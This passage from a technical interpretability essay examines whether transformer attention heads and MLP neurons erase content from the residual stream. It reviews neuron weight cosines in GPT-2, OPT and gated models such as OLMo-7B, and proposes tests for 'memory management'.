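*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) distinguishes this kind of fading from erasure when it describes a modified transformer with a scratch stream. Layers can erase old content from this stream instead of obscuring it with later additions.

The growth of the stream also affects how to compare neurons in different layers. If the stream's norm is five times as large, a neuron needs five times the product $\lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert\, \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert$ for the same gain. Heimersheim and Turner found that the output-value matrices of GPT2-XL's heads grow at roughly the same rate as the heads' outputs. To their surprise, none of the MLP weights they plotted grew at the expected rate. A cosine of −0.8 may therefore mean much weaker erasure in a late MLP layer than in an early one.

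Even if layer normalisation prevents exact deletion, approximate deletion can still be useful. If a neuron's gain varies between −0.8 and −1.25, it still removes at least 94% of the feature's squared strength, and so nearly all the noise that the feature causes. A model may also be able to predict $\sigma$. At the first position, which often holds a special start token, attention can't bring in anything from other positions. With that token there, the stream is the same for every text, so fixed weights can cancel a vector exactly. Heimersheim and Turner were also surprised to see the stream get shorter at some layers in several models from the research group EleutherAI. This can only happen if later outputs cancel part of the stream, and they suggest that these models may have learned to predict the scale.

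Mathematical constructions avoid the problem by controlling the scale. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that an MLP layer can exactly remove a vector of length 1 if it normalises only the entries that hold this vector. Since the length is known in advance, the normalisation loses no information. The paper also covers a vector $\delta$ of any length that an earlier layer wrote to blank entries. The inputs that produced $\delta$ are still in the stream, so a later layer can recompute $\delta$ from them and output $-\delta$, which restores the earlier state. In principle, a component can therefore erase a vector without reading it. Ordinary language models cannot normalise selected entries, so these proofs don't directly apply to them.

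### How an attention head erases

For a head, suppose the stream at position $i$ contains $c\,v$, where $v$ is an eigenvector of the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and $c$ says how much of $v$ is there. The head multiplies this part by $\lambda$, weights it by $A_{ii}$, the attention that position $i$ pays to itself, and adds the result to the stream. If the attention weights stay fixed, $c\,v$ becomes

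$$\Big(1 + \frac{A_{ii}\,\lambda}{\sigma}\Big)\, c\,v .$$

The head's gain along $v$ is therefore $A_{ii}\lambda/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = -0.8$, a head that attends only to its own position leaves 20% of the feature, and one that puts half its attention there and half on irrelevant positions leaves 60%. The same eigenvalue has almost no effect at $\sigma = 10$. The "large negative eigenvalues" that Elhage and colleagues mention have to be large compared with $\sigma$.

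Their paper also suggests treating the residual stream as an extra "identity" head that attends only to the current token and copies everything unchanged, so all its eigenvalues are 1. An erasing head contributes eigenvalues near $-\sigma$ in a few directions, which cancel the identity head's copy in those directions.

An attention head is better suited to erasing than a neuron for two reasons. First, once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is a linear function of what it reads, so a single head can shrink positive and negative amounts equally. Second, a head can act on many directions at once. In GPT-2 Small, $W_{OV}$ has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues, so one head could in principle erase up to 64 directions. But the head cannot vary which of these it erases from token to token, because the attention weight scales them all together.

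The head can still erase $v$ while attending to other positions if the stream contains the same amount of $v$ everywhere, as it might when $v$ represents "this text is in French". The head's attention weights sum to 1, so it subtracts the right amount of $v$ wherever it attends.

### Why several heads may share the work

All heads in a layer read the stream before any of them writes to it, so their gains add. Six heads with a gain of −0.15 each remove 90% of a feature. In successive layers, each component reads what the previous one left. Two gains of −0.5 therefore leave a quarter of the feature in successive layers, whereas they would remove all of it in the same layer.

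*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports that six heads in a four-layer model share the erasing in this way, but gives no reason for it. One possible reason is that a single head's attention to the current token fluctuates. If six heads contribute equally and their fluctuations are independent, the relative fluctuation of the total gain is about 40% of a single head's. With a steadier gain, the heads leave less of the earlier write behind and overshoot less often.

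Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, doesn't discourage sharing either. To produce an eigenvalue of size $p$ along one direction, a head needs a reading weight and a writing weight whose product is $p$. The penalty is smallest when both weights equal $\sqrt{p}$, which gives $2p$. Six heads that each produce $p/6$ have the same total penalty, $2p$, as one head that produces all of $p$. Training may spread the work because every head in the layer reads the same leftover content and nothing favors concentrating the work in one head.

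### Five tests for memory management

So far this shows only that ordinary components are able to erase. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a survey of interpretability research, still lists memory management as a hypothesis. To count as memory management, an observed case would have to pass five tests:

1. An identifiable component wrote the direction.
2. Other components used it.
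3. A later component removes it.
4. The removal depends causally on the writing.
5. Stopping the removal makes unrelated features harder to read.

Evidence that passes the tests for an identified writer, a removal and causal dependence would establish erasure, which is claim (b). Use by other components matters because memory management clears content that other components have already used, whereas an output that no component uses could be a mistake that a later component corrects. Harm to unrelated features distinguishes claim (c) from other explanations for erasure.

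These tests resemble the definition by Dao and colleagues, in which one component writes a direction, others use it, and a later one writes its negative. The last condition differs, because Dao and colleagues require that the cleared direction be used again, either by later components that write different information to it or by the unembedding, which reads it. Such reuse is weaker evidence of the erasure's purpose than harm to unrelated features, because later outputs in a crowded stream will overlap with almost any direction, whether or not something cleared it first.

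A researcher can test whether a component's output is still needed by deleting it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) did this in small two-layer transformers that sort numbers. In one experiment, the researchers removed the first attention layer's output as soon as the first MLP layer had read it, so all later computation ran without it. Some of the trained models failed under this kind of deletion, including two whose second attention layer relies on more than the first MLP layer's output. In such a model, early erasure would destroy information it still needs.

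Testing causal dependence requires a more selective intervention, in which the researcher subtracts the writer's output only from what the suspected eraser reads. If the eraser then stops writing the negative, its erasure depended on that output. If the eraser keeps writing it, the researcher needs a follow-up test that changes the inputs of both the writer and the eraser, because a component can also erase by computing the old vector a second time.

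Harm to unrelated features is the hardest to demonstrate. If a model's predictions get worse when a researcher stops the removal, the old feature may be interfering with others, or it may itself be promoting the wrong next word. To tell these apart, the researcher would have to count how often neurons that detect unrelated features now fire by mistake. The researcher should also hold $\sigma$ fixed, since putting the old content back usually lengthens the stream and so weakens every other reading, even if no directions overlap. A random vector of the same size would be a useful control. If it did as much damage as the old content, the damage would come from crowding in general and not from what the old feature means.

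### Do narrower streams show more erasure?

If erasure is a form of memory management, models with narrower streams should also show more of it, other things being equal. When $k$ features are active in a stream of $d$ dimensions, the squared noise is about $k/d$, and erasing $m$ of them lowers it by $m/d$. Halving the width doubles this benefit, while the number of neurons needed for erasing stays the same. If components erase only to correct wrong guesses, there is no obvious reason to expect more erasure in narrower streams.

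Hand-built transformers fit this reasoning. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions, notes that designers who don't need to save dimensions typically let each layer write only to empty entries, so no layer has to erase anything. The constructions in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* do erase, because they run the same layers repeatedly and must reuse the same entries. But their designers chose to reuse space, so these constructions aren't evidence that transformers learn to do so in training.

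No published study seems to have measured how erasure changes with the width of the stream. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) comes close by estimating, for eight models, how many directions carry most of the variation in the stream. Outside the small subspaces most closely tied to the prediction, the estimates ranged from 33 to 65 and did not rise with width. They were 36 and 42.5 for the two widest models, which have 8,192 dimensions, and at the top of the range for the two narrowest, which have 2,880.

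If the number of active features stays about the same as the stream widens, $k/d$ falls and wide models have less reason to erase. That result would also count somewhat against scarcity, since models short of room would probably use extra room when they got it. The measure can't settle this, because it gives most weight to the few strongest directions, so it could miss many faint features, and because its values depend heavily on the prompts.

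Models suitable for a direct test already exist. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) compares models from EleutherAI's Pythia family that have the same depth but different widths, although it studies their gradients and not erasure. However, other parts of these models grow along with the stream. If the number of neurons grows in proportion, a wider model has as many neurons per stream dimension as a narrow one, and its stream may be no less crowded. The six models in which Mak and Flanigan enlarged the stream while keeping parameters and computation almost constant would allow a cleaner comparison.

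Such a test should measure how much of each component's output later components remove, not just count neurons with negative cosines. In a narrower stream, unrelated directions have cosines further from zero by chance. About 1% of random pairs have a cosine below −0.2 in 128 dimensions, but almost none do in 768, so a count could appear to confirm the prediction even if no component erased anything.

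In the closest existing result, from the Deep Delta Learning experiments, an explicit erase step helped somewhat more in the ordinary stream than in the larger one. The difference is in the predicted direction but could be chance. The experiments also measured how much an added erase step helps, not how much ordinary transformers erase by themselves.

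## What do the weights of neurons in GPT-2-style models show?

Elhage and colleagues reported that some neurons have very negative input-output cosines, but gave no numbers. Two later studies made the first systematic measurements, in models with ungated neurons, an older design. One found that the most frequently active neurons write roughly the opposite of what they read. The other found thousands of neurons that each detect a particular word, and most of them write against that word.

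### Negative cosines in frequently active neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) examined all of the roughly 172,000 neurons in three small models (Pythia-160M and retrained copies of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium). They computed each neuron's input-output cosine after folding layer normalisation into the input weights. They also ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and recorded each neuron's activation frequency, the share of tokens at which its activation is above zero.

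Almost all neurons with a very high activation frequency have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network (the first three layers of GPT-2 Small or the first six of GPT-2 Medium). The depth pattern is different in gated models, where Gerstner and Schütze found the highest median cosines in the early-middle layers. Across all neurons, the cosines between input and output weights range from about −0.8 to 0.8. A cosine of −0.8 is an angle of 143 degrees, so even the most extreme neurons are 37 degrees away from writing the exact opposite of what they read.

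The researchers list this result among several "mysteries" and do not interpret it. In the peer-reviewed journal version of *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, published in June 2024, the result appears in an appendix, still unexplained. The paper doesn't give the number of these neurons or quantify the strength of the relationship. It also doesn't mention the converse, whether most neurons with strongly negative cosines are active often, which matters here because the 2021 suggestion started from the cosines.

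Chance cannot explain cosines this negative. In the 1,024 dimensions of GPT-2 Medium, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so −0.8 is roughly 26 standard deviations from zero. If the weights of the model's 98,304 neurons were random, the most negative cosine would be about −0.13. Trained weights may use some dimensions much more than others, which makes large cosines more likely. But even if all the weights lay in the same 100 dimensions, −0.8 would still be eight standard deviations from zero.

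A neuron at the limit of −0.8 can still erase a feature completely, because its input weights need not point along the feature it reads. A neuron with this cosine can remove at most 64% of the squared strength of content along its input direction, but it can remove all of a feature that points in a different direction. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A neuron with input weights (1, 0) would react to both. With input weights (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles to B, it reacts only to A. To erase A, it has to write along (−1, 0), which makes its input-output cosine exactly −0.8. With output weights of the right length, this neuron removes A completely and leaves B untouched.

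In a stream with many overlapping features, even a neuron that erases a feature perfectly may therefore have a cosine well short of −1. The same reasoning would explain why the cosines of neurons that strengthen a feature stop short of 1, but not why both limits are close to 0.8 in magnitude.

### What a neuron does if it is almost always active

For inputs above 1, GELU is almost the identity, as Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, points out. If a neuron's input is nearly always in that range, the neuron acts almost linearly:

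$$n(x) \approx \Big( \frac{w_{\text{in}} \cdot x}{\sigma} + b \Big)\, w_{\text{out}} = \bar z\, w_{\text{out}} + \delta\, w_{\text{out}} .$$

Here $b$ is the neuron's bias, $\bar z$ is the average of the bracketed expression over all tokens, and $\delta$ is the deviation from that average at the current token. The neuron therefore writes a vector that is the same at every token, plus a part that varies with the stream.

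The constant part is much larger than the varying part. Gurnee and colleagues found that most neurons' inputs roughly follow a normal distribution. If such an input is positive at 99% of tokens, its mean is 2.3 times its standard deviation, and the constant part makes up about 84% of the neuron's mean squared output. So most of what the neuron writes carries no information about the token.

These neurons may be correcting a constant offset. The streams of all tokens may share some average vector, and a neuron that reads this vector and writes its negative would shrink it. This would free little room, because a constant vector adds almost the same error to every reading of a feature, and the biases of later components can absorb that error.

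But each MLP layer in GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector at every token, its output bias, which may cancel the constant part. Suppose the stream holds either 1 or −1 along a neuron's input direction. The neuron has a bias of 3 and writes its activation back along the same direction with a gain of −1. Its activation is 4 or 2, so it adds −4 or −2. If the output bias adds 3, the total change is −1 or 1, and the stream ends at zero in both cases. A single frequently active neuron with a large bias can thus erase both signs of a feature, which otherwise takes two neurons.

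Even so, a neuron of this kind removes the same share of its input direction at every token, whether or not later components still use the content, so it differs from a neuron that deletes a feature after use. This would free room if only the first layers use what lies along that direction, which is possible. In the first quarter of the network, the stream contains little besides the token embedding, the position embedding and the output of a few layers. But the model may also simply work better with, for example, position information at full strength in the first layer and at half strength afterwards. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the neurons' biases, the layers' output biases and the average stream, none of which the paper reports for the frequently active neurons.

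The frequently active neurons also do not recur across training runs. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of each GPT-2 model, trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in the other copies whose activations correlated with it most closely. They then subtracted a baseline from this correlation, which was the best correlation the neuron reached after they randomly mixed the neurons within each of the other copies. The frequently active neurons scored low on this measure.

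A low score could mean that these neurons do nothing important, but we should also expect one if the neurons act linearly. Suppose one neuron halves the stream's content along the first axis and another halves it along the second. Two neurons that halve the content along the two diagonals have exactly the same joint effect. Nothing in training favors one pair over the other, so different runs will probably produce different pairs. All five copies could therefore shrink the same directions without having any of these neurons in common. Testing this would require comparing the neurons' joint effect across copies.

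Balogh provides some evidence that early layers are close to linear, though he measured whole layers and not single neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, he replaced one MLP layer at a time with the linear map that fitted it best. Replacing any one of layers 2 to 15, counting from 0, raised the loss by only about 0.016 to 0.025. But replacing a layer that adds little to the stream would also raise the loss only slightly, whether or not the layer was close to linear. And in Pythia-160M, where Gurnee and colleagues found the same link between cosine and activation frequency, replacing layer 2 more than doubled the perplexity (the exponential of the loss). At least in that model, other neurons in the early layers must be far from linear.

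### Neurons that write against the token they detect

We cannot tell from a negative cosine what lies along a neuron's input direction or which component wrote it. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, started instead from the tokens that make a neuron fire. They studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and use ReLU, so an inactive neuron writes nothing. The researchers recorded whether each neuron was active, but not how strongly, on more than five million tokens of text and code.

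To find token detectors, they first selected neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations. Of these tokens, they kept only those at which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time. If the remaining tokens still accounted for 95% of the neuron's activations, it counted as a detector. Such a neuron almost always fires at its tokens, whatever text precedes them, and almost never at others.

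The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors in the first half of its layers. They are a small minority of the neurons there, since a single layer has more than 35,000. Most detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Each layer covers at most about 1,500 tokens, but later layers mostly detect tokens that earlier ones do not, so together they cover more than 10,000.

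Voita and colleagues then compared each detector's output weights with the vectors that represent the tokens in the vocabulary. This shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely, if one ignores later components. The "school" detector in layer 10 promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", all of which often follow "school". It most strongly suppresses "school" and its variants. A "weather" detector in layer 5 promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather".

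Over 80% of the detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. If the signs were random, about half would, and with thousands of detectors, chance could shift that share by only a percentage point or two. Some neurons might lower the scores of most of the vocabulary, which could account for part of the 80% but not for the triggers ranking last in the whole vocabulary in the examples. Voita and colleagues note that the triggers do not rank so low for every detector.

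The detectors also appear in layers with neurons to spare. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired across over 20 million tokens. Erasing takes many neurons, but that matters little when most of a layer is idle. Idle neurons also weaken the argument that the stream must be crowded because so many neurons share it, since they write nothing to it.

Larger OPT models have more detectors, though one might expect fewer if detectors existed to free room, since larger models have wider streams. But larger models also have many more neurons, and the paper doesn't break down the 80% by model size. The 350-million-parameter model is an exception, with no idle neurons and no comparable specialisation in particular tokens. It is also the only one that applies layer normalisation after each attention and MLP layer instead of before.

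### Do these neurons remove the token embedding?

The token detectors come closer to showing erasure than the negative cosines, because the earlier content has a known source, the token embedding, and each detector fires on its token in nearly every context. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes the current token rather than just obscuring it with later additions. They believe this is the first example of a mechanism specialised in removal.

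But the study shows only the direction of the detectors' output, not how much of the embedding they remove. That amount depends on how strongly each detector fires, which the researchers did not record. They also did not delete any detectors to see whether more of the embedding would survive, or remove the embedding from a detector's input to see whether the detector would stop firing. It might keep firing, because a detector in layer 10 could be responding to something that an earlier layer computed from the token.

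The comparison with the vocabulary also depends on the model using the same vectors for its embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does. A neuron that writes against a token's output vector then also reduces that token's embedding. In a model with separate vectors, a neuron can make "school" a less likely next word without removing any of the embedding of "school".

Balogh measured something closer to the total effect in GPT-2 Medium. He split the input of an MLP layer into the token's embedding and everything else, and found a cosine of about −0.35 between the two. He interprets this as later components overwriting the token's identity. In the last layer, the embedding has a length of about 3.1 and the rest has a length of 9.7. With a cosine of −0.35, the rest would contribute about −3.4 along the embedding's direction, which is enough to cancel the embedding completely.

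However, Balogh says he took these inputs after layer normalisation, but he subtracts the original embedding. Even if the normalised vector were unrelated to the embedding, subtracting the embedding would leave a remainder that points partly against it. With the lengths above, the cosine between the two would be −0.32, almost the value he found. His measurement therefore cannot distinguish erasure from the fading that layer normalisation causes.

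Removing the entire embedding would not necessarily remove the information it carries. The "school" detector fires only at variants of "school", so its output indicates that one of them is present. Gurnee and colleagues found similar single-word neurons in GPT-2, mostly in the first two layers, and interpret them as an extension of the embedding that holds more detail about the token. Single-word neurons are the most common type among the neurons that recur across training runs. As a group, the recurring neurons have relatively high input-output cosines for their layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that single-word neurons mostly write against what they read. The erasure and extension accounts are compatible if the detectors replace the raw embedding with a more useful description of the same token.

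Such an exchange could free space in the residual stream, but it would be useful even if the stream had plenty. In a model that uses the same vectors for input and output, a leftover embedding of "school" raises the probability that the next word is "school" again, which is rarely right. A neuron that subtracts the embedding corrects this error, much as some late neurons in GPT-2 Medium lower the logits of whole groups of tokens. The detectors are in early layers, but they could still serve this purpose, because the stream is a sum and a correction made in layer 1 stays in it until the prediction. The token is also easiest to detect early, before other components have added much.

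## What do the weights of neurons in newer, gated models show?

GPT-2, Pythia and OPT have ungated neurons, but many newer language models use gated neurons, which are better suited to erasing. A single gated neuron can shrink the stream's content along a direction whether that content is positive or negative, and it can limit this to cases where some other feature is present. In trained gated models, however, neurons whose weights would strengthen what they read far outnumber those whose weights would weaken it. Weights are also less reliable evidence of what a neuron does than in GPT-2, because the gate can reverse the neuron's effect.

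### How a gated neuron can erase

A gated neuron reads the stream along two directions, the gate weights $w_{\text{gate}}$ and the linear input weights $w_{\text{in}}$, and multiplies the results:

$$n(x) = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}} .$$

Here $x$ is the normalised stream. The function $\text{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ closely resembles GELU. The Llama and OLMo models use Swish, while Google's Gemma models use GELU.

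Let $z$ be the gate's reading, $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$. Along its linear input direction, the neuron has a gain of

$$g = \text{Swish}(z)\, \frac{\lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert\, \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert \cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}})}{\sigma} .$$

If the output weights point against the linear input weights and the gate is open ($z$ is clearly positive), the gain is negative. The linear reading keeps its sign because it doesn't pass through an activation function, so the neuron shrinks both positive and negative amounts.

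Suppose $w_{\text{in}} = (1, 0)$, $w_{\text{gate}} = (0, 1)$, $w_{\text{out}} = (-0.5, 0)$ and $\sigma = 1$. If the stream is (2, 2), the neuron adds (−1.76, 0), leaving 0.24 of the 2 units along the first axis. If the stream is (−2, 2), it adds (1.76, 0), leaving −0.24. A single ReLU neuron cannot shrink both the positive and the negative value. If the stream is (2, 0), the gate's reading is zero and the neuron adds nothing. The imaginary "Apple" neuron could work this way, with gate weights that read "this text is about computers" and linear input weights that read "fruit".

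The gate also makes exact erasure harder. If the gate's reading in the example rises from 2 to 4, the gain goes from −0.88 to −1.96, which flips the feature's sign and leaves it almost as strong as before. Layer normalisation adds to the problem because it rescales both readings. When the gate is wide open, the gain is roughly proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so a neuron with a gain of −1 at $\sigma = 10$ has a gain of about −0.64 at $\sigma = 12.5$, compared with −0.8 for an ungated neuron.

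A slightly negative gate reverses the neuron's effect, because Swish dips to about −0.28 before it returns to zero. With the stream at (2, −1), the neuron in the example adds 0.27 to the first component, strengthening what it would otherwise erase. Such small negative values can affect a model's output. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) reports that setting only the negative inputs of the activation function to zero, in a small group of neurons, disrupted the model's grammar, while control interventions left it largely intact.

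A neuron can erase both positive and negative amounts only if its gate reads a separate direction. If the gate in the example also read the first axis, the neuron would remove 88% of an amount of 2 and 37% of an amount of 1, but it would push an amount of −1 further from zero, to −1.13.

### Six classes of neurons

Gerstner and Schütze classified every neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They mention the idea that negative cosines may serve to delete information conditionally, but attribute it to a 2022 paper on superposition instead of the 2021 paper in which it appears.

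For each neuron, the researchers computed the cosines between all three pairs of weight vectors. Reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves a neuron's output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. But it flips the sign of the cosine between the gate and output weights, so only the size of that cosine is informative. The researchers treated a cosine as different from zero if its size exceeded 0.5, which gives six classes. The last column totals their counts for OLMo-7B, an open model with 352,256 neurons in 32 layers.

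| Class | Cosine of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | Size of the cosine of $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 260 (0.1%) |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 122,347 (34.7%) |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 847 (0.2%) |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 12,483 (3.5%) |
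| Proportional change | near zero | above 0.5 | 23,942 (6.8%) |
| Orthogonal output | near zero | below 0.5 | 192,377 (54.6%) |

The neuron in the first example is a conditional depletion neuron. It would be a depletion neuron if its gate also read the first axis. A proportional change neuron adds or subtracts the direction its gate reads, by an amount that depends on the linear reading. An orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction it does not read.

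These cosines are far too large to be due to chance, since random cosines in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional stream have a standard deviation of about 0.016. But 0.5 is a lenient threshold for erasure because, as with ungated neurons, a neuron with a cosine of −0.5 can free at most a quarter of the squared strength it reads.

### Strengthening is more common than weakening

In all 12 models, the median input-output cosine is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, which Gerstner and Schütze consider representative, about 25% of neurons write to a direction they read, and up to 50% do in layers 7 to 11. Across the whole model, more than 80% of the neurons that do this are conditional enrichment neurons. The other four classes that write to a direction they read, including depletion, therefore make up less than 5% of the model's neurons.

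The mix of neuron types varies between models. In the first layer of Yi-6B, 68% of neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The OLMo models have more conditional depletion neurons than most models, typically in middle to late layers. In OLMo-1B, they reach 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of 16. But even in OLMo-7B, the two enrichment classes together outnumber the two depletion classes by about nine to one.

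Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the many conditional enrichment neurons help the model recall facts. Such a neuron might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin", a related concept whose direction is similar but not identical. The neurons' cosines fit this idea, since they cluster well below 1 in most layers. As in GPT-2, hardly any neuron writes exactly what it reads or the exact opposite.

Strengthening is the more common design by nine to one, but the minority of neurons that erase could still erase a great deal. OLMo-7B has about three conditional depletion neurons for each of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, and each one can remove both positive and negative values along its direction. If their directions were spread out and their gates opened at the right moments, there would be enough of them to clear every dimension about three times on the way through the network.

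The ratio also doesn't measure how often each neuron is active. In *GLUScope*, which presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's input-output cosine and the share of tokens at which its gate is open. Weakening neurons are therefore active more often than a count suggests, and strengthening neurons less often. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar link between negative cosines and frequent activity in ungated models.

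### Which neurons might be clearing memory?

Gerstner and Schütze also sorted OLMo-7B's neurons by how their output weights affect the vocabulary. Some neurons strongly promote or suppress a small set of tokens, and others divide the vocabulary into a part they promote and a part they suppress. Less than 1% of all neurons fall into these groups, compared with 35% of the 847 depletion neurons.

Many depletion neurons seem to adjust the next-word prediction. This fits their concentration in the last few layers, where little computation remains that could use any space they free. No neuron or head comes after the last MLP layer, so an erasure there can only change the input to the unembedding.

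Conditional depletion neurons are better candidates for memory management. Only about 1% of them fall into these groups, close to the share among all neurons, and they tend to appear earlier, with more layers still to run after them. But it is unclear what they remove. A neuron with no clear effect on the vocabulary might clear an old feature or correct an intermediate result unrelated to any single token.

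OLMo-7B has only two entropy neurons, both in the last layer, and both are also conditional depletion neurons. An entropy neuron writes to directions that hardly affect any token directly. It changes the length of the residual stream vector, and the final normalisation then makes the whole prediction more or less confident. Removing content can therefore be useful because it changes the normalisation scale $\sigma$, even if the content wasn't interfering with anything.

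### A neuron that weakens and strengthens "again"

The weights of neuron 9634 in layer 31, the last layer of OLMo-7B, look like a clear case of depletion. Its output weights point towards the token "again", and both its gate and its linear input weights point the other way. (The signs here follow *GLUScope*, since the 2025 paper reverses those of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$.) Its input-output cosine is −0.85. The cosine between its gate and linear input weights is 0.72, so the two readings should usually have the same sign.

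Gerstner and Schütze found that they usually don't.

| Gate's reading | Linear reading | Share of activations | What the neuron adds | Typical context of the strongest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | less "again" | the next word is "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | negative | 17.3% | slightly more "again" | "again" is plausible, for example after "once" |
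| positive | positive | part of the remaining 15% | more "again" | no clear pattern |
| negative | positive | part of the remaining 15% | slightly less "again" | no clear pattern |

Most often, the linear reading indicates that "again" is present in the stream, the gate's reading indicates the opposite, and the neuron reduces "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this keeps the model from predicting "again" where a similar adverb belongs. But when both readings indicate "again", the gate is slightly negative, so Swish is negative too, and the neuron reinforces "again". These reinforcing activations reach at most 1.58, while the strongest of the opposite sign reach −5.12, so a tool that recorded only the strongest activations would have missed them.

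This neuron erases selectively. It lowers "again" where the evidence is mixed and raises it where the word fits, as we would expect if its role were to correct the prediction. If its role were to free room in the residual stream, it would more plausibly remove "again" whenever the model no longer needs it.

The 67.7% may depend less on the meaning of the text than these examples suggest. The two reading directions are about 44 degrees apart, so if the stream varied evenly around zero, the gate reading would be positive and the linear reading negative at only about 12% of tokens. The stream probably contains a fairly constant part that keeps the gate reading positive and the linear reading negative. If so, much of the neuron's output could be a subtraction of "again" at tokens where the word was never likely.

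The cases where both readings are positive are relevant to claim (a). In these cases the stream contains "minus again" for no apparent reason in the text, and the neuron cancels some of it. Gerstner and Schütze suggest this may be due to superposition, since unrelated features can happen to add up to something like "minus again", and the neuron would then be removing interference. Unlike memory management, this removes the effect of other features on one direction and leaves most of those features in the stream. They did not test the idea, for instance by identifying which features cause the unwanted content.

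### Why similar weights need not mean the same concept

Two of a neuron's weight vectors can be at right angles and still stand for the same concept. Suppose a concept has the direction (1, 1), the gate reads along (1, 0) and the linear input reads along (0, 1). Both reading directions have a cosine of about 0.71 with the concept's direction, but their cosine with each other is 0. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking.

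Double checking makes a neuron more selective. If both weight vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would have a clearly positive activation whenever the first component of the stream was positive, which covers half of the plane. With one vector along each axis, both components have to be positive, which covers a quarter. This selectivity is useful when the stream carries many features. An unrelated feature along (1, 0) opens the gate but gives a linear reading of zero, so the neuron writes nothing, whereas an ungated neuron reading along (1, 1) would respond to that feature.

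The same arrangement allows selective erasure. A neuron that double-checks for (1, 1) and writes along (−1, −1) has an input-output cosine of −0.71, even though it writes exactly against the concept it detects. In OLMo-7B, 604 of the 847 depletion neurons have the pattern this requires: their two reading vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, and their output weights are similar in direction or opposite to both. Most neurons have reading vectors nearly at right angles, but so do random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this alone doesn't show that most neurons double-check.

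Conversely, weight vectors with a large cosine can represent different concepts. Neuron 10900 in layer 29 counts as a conditional depletion neuron, with an input-output cosine of −0.58. Its reading weights respond to predictions such as "today" and "nowadays" and to the absence of "these". Its weights suggest removal, but when the neuron fires, it adds a new guess by promoting "these". Its strongest activation comes at the end of a sentence about how social media tools come and go, where "these days" would be a sensible continuation. The cosine between its gate and output weights has an absolute value of 0.4992, so a slightly lower threshold would have made it an unconditional depletion neuron.

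This neuron and the one for "again" come from a small and unusual sample. For their six main case studies, one for each class, Gerstner and Schütze considered only neurons with a strong effect on particular tokens, and all six are in the last four layers. They acknowledge that they could be accused of cherry-picking and that neurons in earlier layers may behave differently. They also did not delete any neurons, and they left it to future work to test whether depletion neurons really remove attributes that the prediction doesn't need.

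### Why do GPT-2's weakening neurons sit early?

In ungated models, most of the frequently active neurons with strongly negative cosines are in the first quarter of the network, and OPT's token detectors are in the first half. In gated models, the depletion classes appear mostly in later layers, and Gerstner and Schütze conclude that the internal structure of these models is quite different. They note that the token detectors may not be depletion neurons as they define them, because Voita and colleagues identified the detectors by their activations, not their weights.

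The difference may come partly from the method. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measured how neurons respond to a small change in the stream. For each neuron, they computed the gradient of its activation, which is the direction in the stream that raises the activation fastest. They averaged this gradient over a set of texts and took its dot product with the neuron's output weights. A negative result means the neuron's output opposes changes that make it more active.

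In ungated models, this measure almost always agrees with the weights. Its sign matched the sign from the weights alone for 96 to 99% of neurons in the small and medium ungated models that Oh and colleagues trained. For a gated neuron, the gradient with respect to the normalised stream has two parts:

$$\text{Swish}'(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{gate}} + \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{in}} .$$

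If a neuron's gate is mostly closed, the output of Swish is slightly negative on average, which reverses the sign of $w_{\text{in}}$'s contribution. A neuron that looks like an enrichment neuron then slightly weakens what it reads on most tokens and strengthens it only when the gate opens.

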